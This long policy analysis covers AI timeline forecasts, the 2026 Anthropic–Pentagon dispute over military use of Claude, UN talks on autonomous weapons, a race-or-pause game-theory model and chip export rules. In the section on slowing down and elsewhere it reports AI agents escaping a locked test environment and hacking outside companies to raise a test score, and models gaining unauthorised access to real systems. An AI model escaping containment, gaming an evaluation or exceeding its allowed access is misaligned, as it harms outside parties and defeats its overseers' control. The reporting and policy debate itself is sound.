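Forecasters outside AI developers and official bodies mostly predict capabilities, so their dates can be compared only indirectly with forecasts of economic growth. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", a June 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the experts' median estimate as an 80% chance that most of the expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding, since AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050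 at only about 40%.

Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner than the Institute's panel does, although the platform's easier criteria probably account for part of the difference. In July 2026, its list of questions showed forecast dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. These dates are closer to Hassabis's forecast than to the panel's.

The CBO's forecast ends in 2036, so its assumption of a 0.1-point boost is easily consistent with AGI arriving in 2050. If AGI arrived in 2032, four years of the forecast would remain, and a boost that small would make sense only if adoption were slow or bottlenecks were severe. The OBR's forecast ends in early 2032, before the Metaculus date, so it could be right in either case.

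The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that about 46% expected a few actors to remain the only ones able to build frontier AI, while 54% expected that ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Brandt and Segal think the first group of experts expects progress to keep requiring more computing power, and the second expects breakthroughs that make frontier models cheap.

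The respondents agreed more about the economy, with 68% expecting productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors. The published takeaways do not include a growth rate, but who receives the gains matters for national forecasts. If a few American companies captured most of the gains, low growth forecasts for Britain could be right even if developers were right about the technology.

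## How do forecasts bear on the military use of AI?

Armed forces are already buying frontier models, so they have to agree with developers now on what those models may do, whereas budget offices can wait until AI affects output figures before changing their forecasts. In 2026, a disagreement over permitted uses ended Anthropic's contracts with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Both sides expect AI to matter enormously in war, but most of their arguments are about what Anthropic's model Claude can do today and who should decide how to use it.

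### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, now the Super Intelligence Office, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of what followed. The Pentagon's version of Claude had fewer usage restrictions (a developer's limits on what customers may do with its models) than the commercial version. Officials could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

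Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or switch it off after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write a similar permission into every contract for AI services.

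Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

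Amodei refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. In early March he formalised the designation under two separate laws.

### Anthropic's two objections

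In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei gave a different kind of reason for each refusal. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, "may prove critical for our national defense", but said that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability. This objection does not depend on a forecast, and it would weaken as models improve.

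How quickly it would weaken depends on how reliable a weapon has to be. Suppose a system picks the right target 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong target in 100 attacks is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

The system would have to be right about 99.9% of the time to bring that chance below 10%. In practice, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so wrong strikes might happen on fewer occasions but several at a time. Forecasts of AI capability are a poor guide to when models will be this reliable, since METR's best-known time horizons are based on a success rate of only 50%.

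Amodei also worries about a danger that would grow as models improve. In his January essay, he warned that a handful of people could run an army of autonomous drones without needing anyone else to cooperate. A perfectly reliable drone would carry out an illegal order that human soldiers can refuse. In the February statement, he mentioned this danger only briefly, saying that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist.

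His objection to surveillance also gets stronger as AI becomes more capable. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. People used to have some protection because the records were scattered and tedious to read. If an analyst needed eight hours to assemble one person's records into a profile, profiling 330 million people would take about 1.3 million working years. A model that could do it for a dollar each would profile the whole country for $330 million. These figures are illustrative. Current models can already do much of this work, so the objection doesn't depend on powerful AI arriving in 2027.

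A new law could remove this objection, though better models would not. If Congress required a warrant for bought data, Anthropic would have much less reason to restrict what the Pentagon does with that data.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, argued mainly that a supplier should have no further say once the government has decided that an operation is lawful. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a Trump-aligned think tank, put the argument more carefully. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

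This argument doesn't depend on a forecast either, because someone who expects AI to stop improving tomorrow could still think that elected officials should decide how the military uses it.

Anthropic replies that declining to supply something is different from commanding an army. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, which makes the "veto" rather weak. The veto would be stronger if one company's models were far better than everyone else's, or if the military depended on them so much that switching would take years.

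The law may also be a weaker limit than the Pentagon suggests. Officials can comply with every statute and still use bulk data in ways Congress never considered, because the data was much harder to use when Congress wrote the rules. The Pentagon's supporters would say that Congress should then change the law, and that voters cannot remove Anthropic's board. That is a good argument about who should have the final say, but it is less persuasive as a reason for the government to punish a company that refuses to sell in the meantime.

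Michael has also cited practical needs such as missile defence. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 100 kilometres a minute, so people may not have time to approve each shot. He said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the restrictions. Such calls would be unworkable during a missile attack. Anthropic has said that every version of its proposed terms would have allowed missile defence.

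The military has automated this kind of defence for decades without large language models. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself, using radar and conventional software. Speed is already necessary, but the need for Claude depends on a forecast that general-purpose models will soon do something useful that specialised software cannot, such as coordinating a defence against hundreds of different missiles and drones at once.

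In his formal memorandum, Michael also argued that Claude might fail or refuse during an operation, and called it a "black box" that a hostile company controlled. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic and the Pentagon both think Claude is too unpredictable for some military uses. In its case against autonomous weapons, Anthropic mainly fears that Claude will attack the wrong people, while the Pentagon mainly fears that it will not do what commanders ask.

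| Premise | Who relies on it | Needs a forecast? | Effect of better models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI is too unreliable to choose and attack targets | Anthropic | No | Weakens it |
| AI turns legally bought data into mass surveillance | Anthropic | No | Strengthens it |
| A few people could run an automated army | Amodei | Yes | Strengthens it |
| Officials, not suppliers, should decide on lawful uses | Pentagon | No | Little direct effect |
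| Missile defence needs frontier AI | Pentagon | Mostly | Probably strengthens it |
| Claude could fail or refuse during an operation | Pentagon | No | Unclear |

Better models might make fewer mistakes but also act on their trained values in more situations, so they could strengthen or weaken the last premise.

The Pentagon's conduct is harder to defend than its argument about authority. Within a few days it threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security and Anthropic, which makes Claude, as a danger to national security. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". The best defence is that a supplier can be both essential and risky, because its refusal does the most damage when the military has no substitute. But that is a reason to find a second supplier, and it doesn't explain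 why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

### Does Anthropic's conduct fit its predictions?

AFPI has also used Anthropic's warnings about AI against the company. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November AFPI asked the appeal court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's statements about the threat that frontier models pose to the world. If Amodei is right that sole access to powerful AI would let one country dominate all others, a government could hardly let a private company set the terms on which its armed forces use it.

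Anthropic can answer that it restricted only two uses and that the Pentagon could buy from its rivals. But this answer gets weaker if Anthropic's forecasts come true, because the best model might then be much more powerful than anything else on sale. Terms of service would be a poor way to control such a system, because a company can change them under financial pressure and a rival can offer looser ones. A statute would bind every supplier, and Amodei partly concedes the weakness of such terms when he says that the law has not caught up with AI.

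Critics can also question Anthropic's timing. The July 2025 agreement would have run until July 2027, and Amodei allowed in his January essay that powerful AI could arrive as early as the start of 2027. He was therefore risking Anthropic's relationship with the government over a reliability problem that, if powerful AI arrived that early, might disappear before the contract ended.

The charge of inconsistency is weaker here, because Amodei also said that powerful AI could be much further off, and because a model can outperform Nobel Prize winners at research while still making mistakes that would be unacceptable in a weapon. In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents support his caution, though they also give the Pentagon some reason to be wary of Claude. A sensible compromise might have been to end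 the restriction on weapons once models passed a reliability test.

Anthropic has consistently wanted democracies to have powerful AI, and it does not appear to object to war in general. It supplied Claude to classified networks before any other frontier developer did, and it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

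### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Hegseth had issued them under two laws. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The first law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their only remaining argument was that officials could not trust the company. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and she permanently blocked the wider ban.

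The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers interference by "any person". The majority decided that the supplier need not be malicious, and that it was enough that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations. It also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation.

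The evidence that Claude would fail in an operation was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two examples that the majority relied on: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had allegedly said that a potential operation would violate its terms. The refusals seem to have occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. If the operation is the one that officials cited in California, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to it.

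However, the appeal court only had to decide whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, not whether a failure was likely, and it gave him the benefit of the doubt on national security. A small chance that a model refuses during combat can meet that standard. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that this law also requires malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full appeal court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request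 was still pending in late November.

At the start of December, one designation against Anthropic was therefore blocked and the other was in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's broader boycott. Anthropic's relations with other agencies are much better. News reports in April said NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also still gives the government's AI testing centre access to its models.

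The financial damage is hard to judge. Anthropic claims that its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but no court has endorsed that figure. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul. That is about 400 times the maximum value of the contract it lost. A smaller company with the same objections might well have given in.

### OpenAI and the other developers

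OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's ban. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, the two sides added in early March that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it buys. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal.

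OpenAI's restriction on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. OpenAI's better protection is technical. It keeps its models on cloud servers, which a drone cannot reach when its connection is jammed. Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

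The restriction on surveillance comes much closer to what Anthropic wanted, which suggests that the Pentagon objected less to the limit than to the way Anthropic insisted on it. But the word "intentionally" excludes accidental surveillance, and one of Anthropic's concerns was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

OpenAI's leaders expect AGI about as soon as Anthropic's expect powerful AI, so different forecasts can't explain why one company signed and the other refused. Staff within the same company also disagreed. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers, who presumably understand the military's needs, also filed in support of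 Anthropic.

| Developer | Policy on military customers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allows most military uses, but not fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans |
| OpenAI | Dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024; accepted "all lawful purposes", with limits, in 2026 |
| Google | Dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025 |
| Meta | Has let US defence agencies and their contractors use its Llama models since November 2024 |
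| xAI | Accepted all lawful uses on classified systems in February 2026 |
| Mistral | Supplies the French armed forces and works with the German defence company Helsing |

Google's change was the largest reversal. It had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Demis Hassabis and his co-author explained the new principles in a February 2025 post. They pointed to global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They also said that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Because that has already happened, it would be a reason to revise a seven-year-old policy whether or not AGI arrives by 2030.

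Meta had less control to give up. Anyone can download the Llama models, so the company cannot stop a foreign army from using them, and its ban on military use mainly restrained customers who were willing to obey it. Researchers linked to the Chinese military had already adapted an early version when Meta relaxed its rules for American agencies.

xAI and Mistral are the clearest evidence that a developer's timeline does not determine its military policy. Musk expects AI to surpass any single person by 2027 at the latest, while Mensch does not believe in AGI, and both sell to armed forces. A French general who wants a model that summarises reports has good reason to buy one from a French company, however slowly AI improves.

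### The Pentagon's strategy and its new command

The January strategy relies more on expectations about the future than the Pentagon's case against Anthropic does. It required officials to make the newest models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. In a section on "responsible AI", Hegseth promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

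Rapid progress is a good argument for the 30-day rule. If time horizons double every four months, an army that takes six months to approve each model will be using one with a horizon about a third as long as the newest model's. But the claim that delay is riskier than poor alignment also depends on how fast rivals adopt AI and how often badly aligned models cause serious harm. Hegseth gave no estimate of either. Faster progress could also make the trade-off worse, because each new model would fail in unfamiliar ways and testers would have only a month to find the failures.

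On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robotic systems across the armed forces. A four-star officer will lead it. The Pentagon has 11 combatant commands and last created one in 2019, so this is a major commitment. The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026) reports a $54.6 billion budget request for autonomous warfare, about 240 times this year's $226 million.

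Hegseth said that cheap computing, "superintelligence" and commercial manufacturing had made precise strikes cheap and widespread, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). He probably meant ordinary AI, because Trump had made "Super Intelligence" the government's name for AI a day earlier. The drones that have changed the war in Ukraine cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. They don't need AI that is smarter than a person, and many have human pilots.

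The command is therefore mostly a response to a war that is already happening. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) says the command is meant to fix a procurement system that cannot keep up with technology. Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons like those Ukraine uses, so much of the command's work might not have conflicted with Anthropic's restrictions. A conflict with those restrictions becomes more likely when enemies jam the link between a drone and its pilot, because armies then have a strong reason to let the drone choose its own target.

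### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed limits on such weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, they agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

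Most states wanted more from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which ended without a binding agreement. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that 163 states had supported a call at the General Assembly in October to negotiate an instrument. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this proposal. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

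The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot predict and those that target people directly. Progress in AI would affect the two bans differently, as it would Anthropic's two objections. Better AI might make a weapon predictable enough to fall outside the first ban, but a weapon that targets people would still violate the second, however accurate it became. States that expect rapid progress therefore have a reason to negotiate the second ban especially carefully, because it will matter more later.

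The convention's members have acted on a forecast before. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before any army had deployed them widely. That ban was easier to accept because the lasers had little military value beyond what other weapons could provide. Autonomous weapons are already useful, and some of the states that have invested most in them oppose a binding treaty.

Brazil's ambassador complained in Geneva that technology is moving faster than diplomacy. If the length of software tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, the rate Anthropic uses, AI would be able to do tasks 64 times as long by the end of the experts' two-year mandate. Software tasks are a poor proxy for what a drone can do on a battlefield, but weapons may still be quite different by the time the experts finish drafting rules for them. Governments would then have to agree in 2028 on whether those rules should be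 binding.

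## Why do similar forecasts lead some to race and others to slow down?

A government that expects superintelligence in 2030 could conclude that it has about four years to build it before its rivals do, or about four years to stop anyone from building it before researchers know how to control it. To choose between these plans, the government also needs to judge how much power the first country to build it would gain, how likely developers are to lose control, and whether rivals would keep a promise to wait.

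People who expect advanced AI soon disagree about whether to race or slow down. Paul Christiano, who sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, wants developers to pause. Elon Musk's forecast is about as early, and he runs a company that is trying to build superintelligence first. Two people who both expect AGI in 2050 could also disagree, since one might want to build up a lead in chips now and the other might see no hurry.

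### The case for racing

The argument for racing starts from the claim that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive and permanent advantage over its rivals. Amodei holds a version of this view. If AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could grow to several years.

The usual objection is that leads in AI are short. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, two Chinese open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones. A country with a six-month lead would have to turn it into lasting power in that time, and weapons factories take longer to build, though cyberattacks would be faster. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops. A leader could lose power if, for example, mass unemployment reached it first, as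 players in RAND's games feared.

Supporters of racing also argue that rivals will not stop. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk openly about AGI, so an American pause that China ignored would probably give China the lead within a year. But this is an argument against the United States pausing alone, and it leaves open whether China would accept a pause that bound both countries. Each country's racing is part of the other's evidence that no such deal is possible.

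Finally, racing makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds. Some people argue that a lead helps because it gives a country time to stop and test. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project expects the winner neither to have much of a lead nor to slow down unilaterally. In a close race, a leader would have to give up most of its advantage for a few months of safety work.

### The case for slowing down

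Nobody has shown how to control an AI much smarter than people, and developers have had trouble controlling weaker ones. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

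One reply is that developers learn from such failures, and that better models make better assistants for safety research. This is a good argument against pausing too early. A year's pause after GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would have taught safety researchers little about today's systems. But if AI now speeds up safety research, an extra six months just before superintelligence could help more than several years at an earlier stage. People who accept that control is unsolved can therefore disagree about when a pause would be most useful.

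Advocates of slowing down also argue that rivals share the danger, since an AI that escapes human control could do harm outside the country that built it. The Hugging Face agents attacked outside companies, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports. A Chinese leader who believes this argument has a selfish reason to want American developers to be careful, and to be careful in return. The argument's weakness is that he may instead trust his own engineers to keep control, or suspect that American warnings are a trick to slow China down.

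A slowdown has drawbacks even if everyone takes part. If Amodei is right that powerful AI could speed up biology about tenfold, each year of delay would postpone roughly a decade of progress at the current pace, and some people would die waiting for treatments. If a pause covered only training, chips would also pile up, so progress might jump when the pause ended. Those who favour slowing down reply that a delay is better than risking a permanent loss of control, because the benefits would still arrive later.

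### A worked example with one date

Suppose countries A and B both expect full-speed development to produce superintelligence in 2030, and each must choose whether to race or pause. All the numbers are invented. A country scores 20 if AI stays under control and neither side dominates, 60 if it gains decisive power, −60 if its rival does, and −100 if people lose control of AI. If both pause, each scores 20.

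If only one country races and keeps control, it has a 50% chance of gaining decisive power. If both race and keep control, there is again a 50% chance that one of them gains decisive power, and each is equally likely to be the winner. The chance of losing control is 5% with one racer and 10% with two, because competitors cut corners to keep up with each other. A country that races alone can then expect

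$$0.05\times(-100)+0.95\times(0.5\times 60+0.5\times 20)=33.$$

The same method gives the other scores. A's score comes first in each pair.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 20, 20 | −24, 33 |
| **A races** | 33, −24 | −1, −1 |

A scores higher by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and score −1, although each would score 20 if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios uses the same term for the competition between AI companies.

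The next table keeps the date at 2030 and changes only the two probabilities. In each pair, the first score is A's result from racing and the second is its result from pausing.

| Chance of decisive power | Chance of losing control (one racer / two) | Race or pause if B pauses | Race or pause if B races | A's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% / 10% | 33 or 20 | −1 or −24 | Always race |
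| 50% | 15% / 30% | 19 or 20 | −23 or −32 | Do what B does |
| 50% | 25% / 50% | 5 or 20 | −45 or −40 | Always pause |
| 10% | 5% / 10% | 17.8 or 20 | 6.2 or 6.4 | Always pause |

Racing stops being the best reply to a pause once the danger is high enough. If $d$ is the chance of decisive power and $r$ is a lone racer's chance of losing control, racing against a country that has paused pays only when

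$$r<\frac{d}{3+d}.$$

At $d=50\%$ the limit is about 14%, and it would be only 25% even if victory were certain to bring decisive power. A small chance of decisive power has much the same effect as a high risk of losing control, which is why the last row favours a pause even though its risk of losing control is as low as in the first row.

Christiano's figures imply at least a 30% chance of losing control if superintelligence arrives while developers are going at full speed. With these payoffs and a 50% chance of decisive power, that estimate would put him in the second or third row. An official who expected superintelligence on the same day but put the danger at 10% would be in the first row and would want to race.

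In the second row, A wants to match B, so its choice depends on whether it can tell what B is doing. A should pause only if it is at least 90% sure that B has paused too. If the dangers rise to 20% and 40%, A needs to be only 20% sure. Countries therefore need less trust to pause as the race becomes more dangerous, provided they agree on how dangerous it is.

In the first row, A gains by cheating even if B is certain to pause, so trust alone is not enough. Inspections could still make a pause hold. Suppose inspectors catch a cheater with probability $m$, early enough for the other country to resume and for both to end up with −1. A cheater's expected payoff is then $33-34m$, which falls below the 20 from an honest pause once $m$ exceeds about 38%, so inspectors could miss most cheating and still make it not worthwhile.

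The choice also depends on values, which are not part of a forecast. If A thinks B's victory would be as bad as losing control and scores it at −100 instead of −60, the third row changes from "always pause" to "do what B does". The example omits, among other things, the harm delay could cause and governments' ability to change their minds. It also treats each country as a single actor, although several companies in each are racing one another.

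### Calls to "pace the frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might move too fast for people to understand or control the results, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods for controlling the pace of automated AI research. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) shows that they were asking for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary. People who thought a slowdown premature could therefore sign.

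The signatories included Amodei, Jack Clark, Jakub Pachocki, Mark Chen and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. xAI was conspicuously absent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed. These shares are small, but they include many of the people who know most about unreleased models.

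Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the letter was far too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. He also saw little use in "security measures" against an AI that can improve itself. His position is closer to a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, which more than 50,000 people had signed when CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. The employees, by contrast, would let development continue until somebody finds a reason to slow it.

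OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Altman said he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development, which OpenAI said would arise "at some point in the future".

A developer can want a slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone, as Anthropic has done. In February 2026 it removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Critics can fairly complain that a safety promise is worth little if it lapses when competition gets hard. But the two decisions are consistent if Anthropic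 thinks it faces the situation in the second row of the table, where the best response is to do what the others do.

Fear of China also limits the kind of slowdown Anthropic will accept. In a July statement on open-weight models, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Amodei warned of authoritarian governments building AI "more powerful than those built by the US". He signed the employees' letter within days. He wants a slowdown that doesn't let such a government overtake the United States, which is much harder to arrange than a slowdown among American companies.

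Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, then coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Doing so gives up little of its lead and would give other developers some way to check whether Anthropic was keeping a later agreement. Coordination between developers may conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

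Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Neither statement committed a company to train its models more slowly. Three days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported.

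Zuckerberg's example is some evidence against the letter's claim that nobody can slow down alone without falling too far behind. OpenAI also paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. These delays were short, though, and a company can postpone one model without losing much ground. A year's delay would test his view better. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounds less relaxed than Zuckerberg. In November he wrote that he found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

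### Washington's answer

Trump rejected a slowdown on 26 September, the day after he and Xi Jinping agreed on an AI safety channel, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. In Shenzhen in November he called AI "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it". He has not given a probability of losing control of AI, but he presumably thinks it is low, since he considers the technology almost completely good.

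The Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, has also stressed the risk of not being first. Both concerns are reasonable in the first two rows of the table, where a country that pauses alone does worse than one that races. But the employees agreed that nobody should have to slow down alone and asked for help with a joint slowdown. An official who wants to reject that request needs a different argument, perhaps that China would cheat or that inspectors could not catch it.

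Congress is more divided. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted Wang's essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

### Chip controls and their exceptions

The United States has done more to slow China's AI than its own, mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips. Chinese companies commonly get round these restrictions by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against this practice. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. A few days before its release, Bessent had complained about delays at the Commerce Department.

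An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed and numerical precision. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

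An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision common in training. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 750 of them running for 90 days would do

$$750\times 10^{15}\times 0.4\times (7.8\times 10^{6}) \approx 2.3\times 10^{24}\ \text{operations,}$$

roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The limit is therefore well below what a company needs to train a frontier model. It applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones. That would be awkward for training but quite useful for running finished models.

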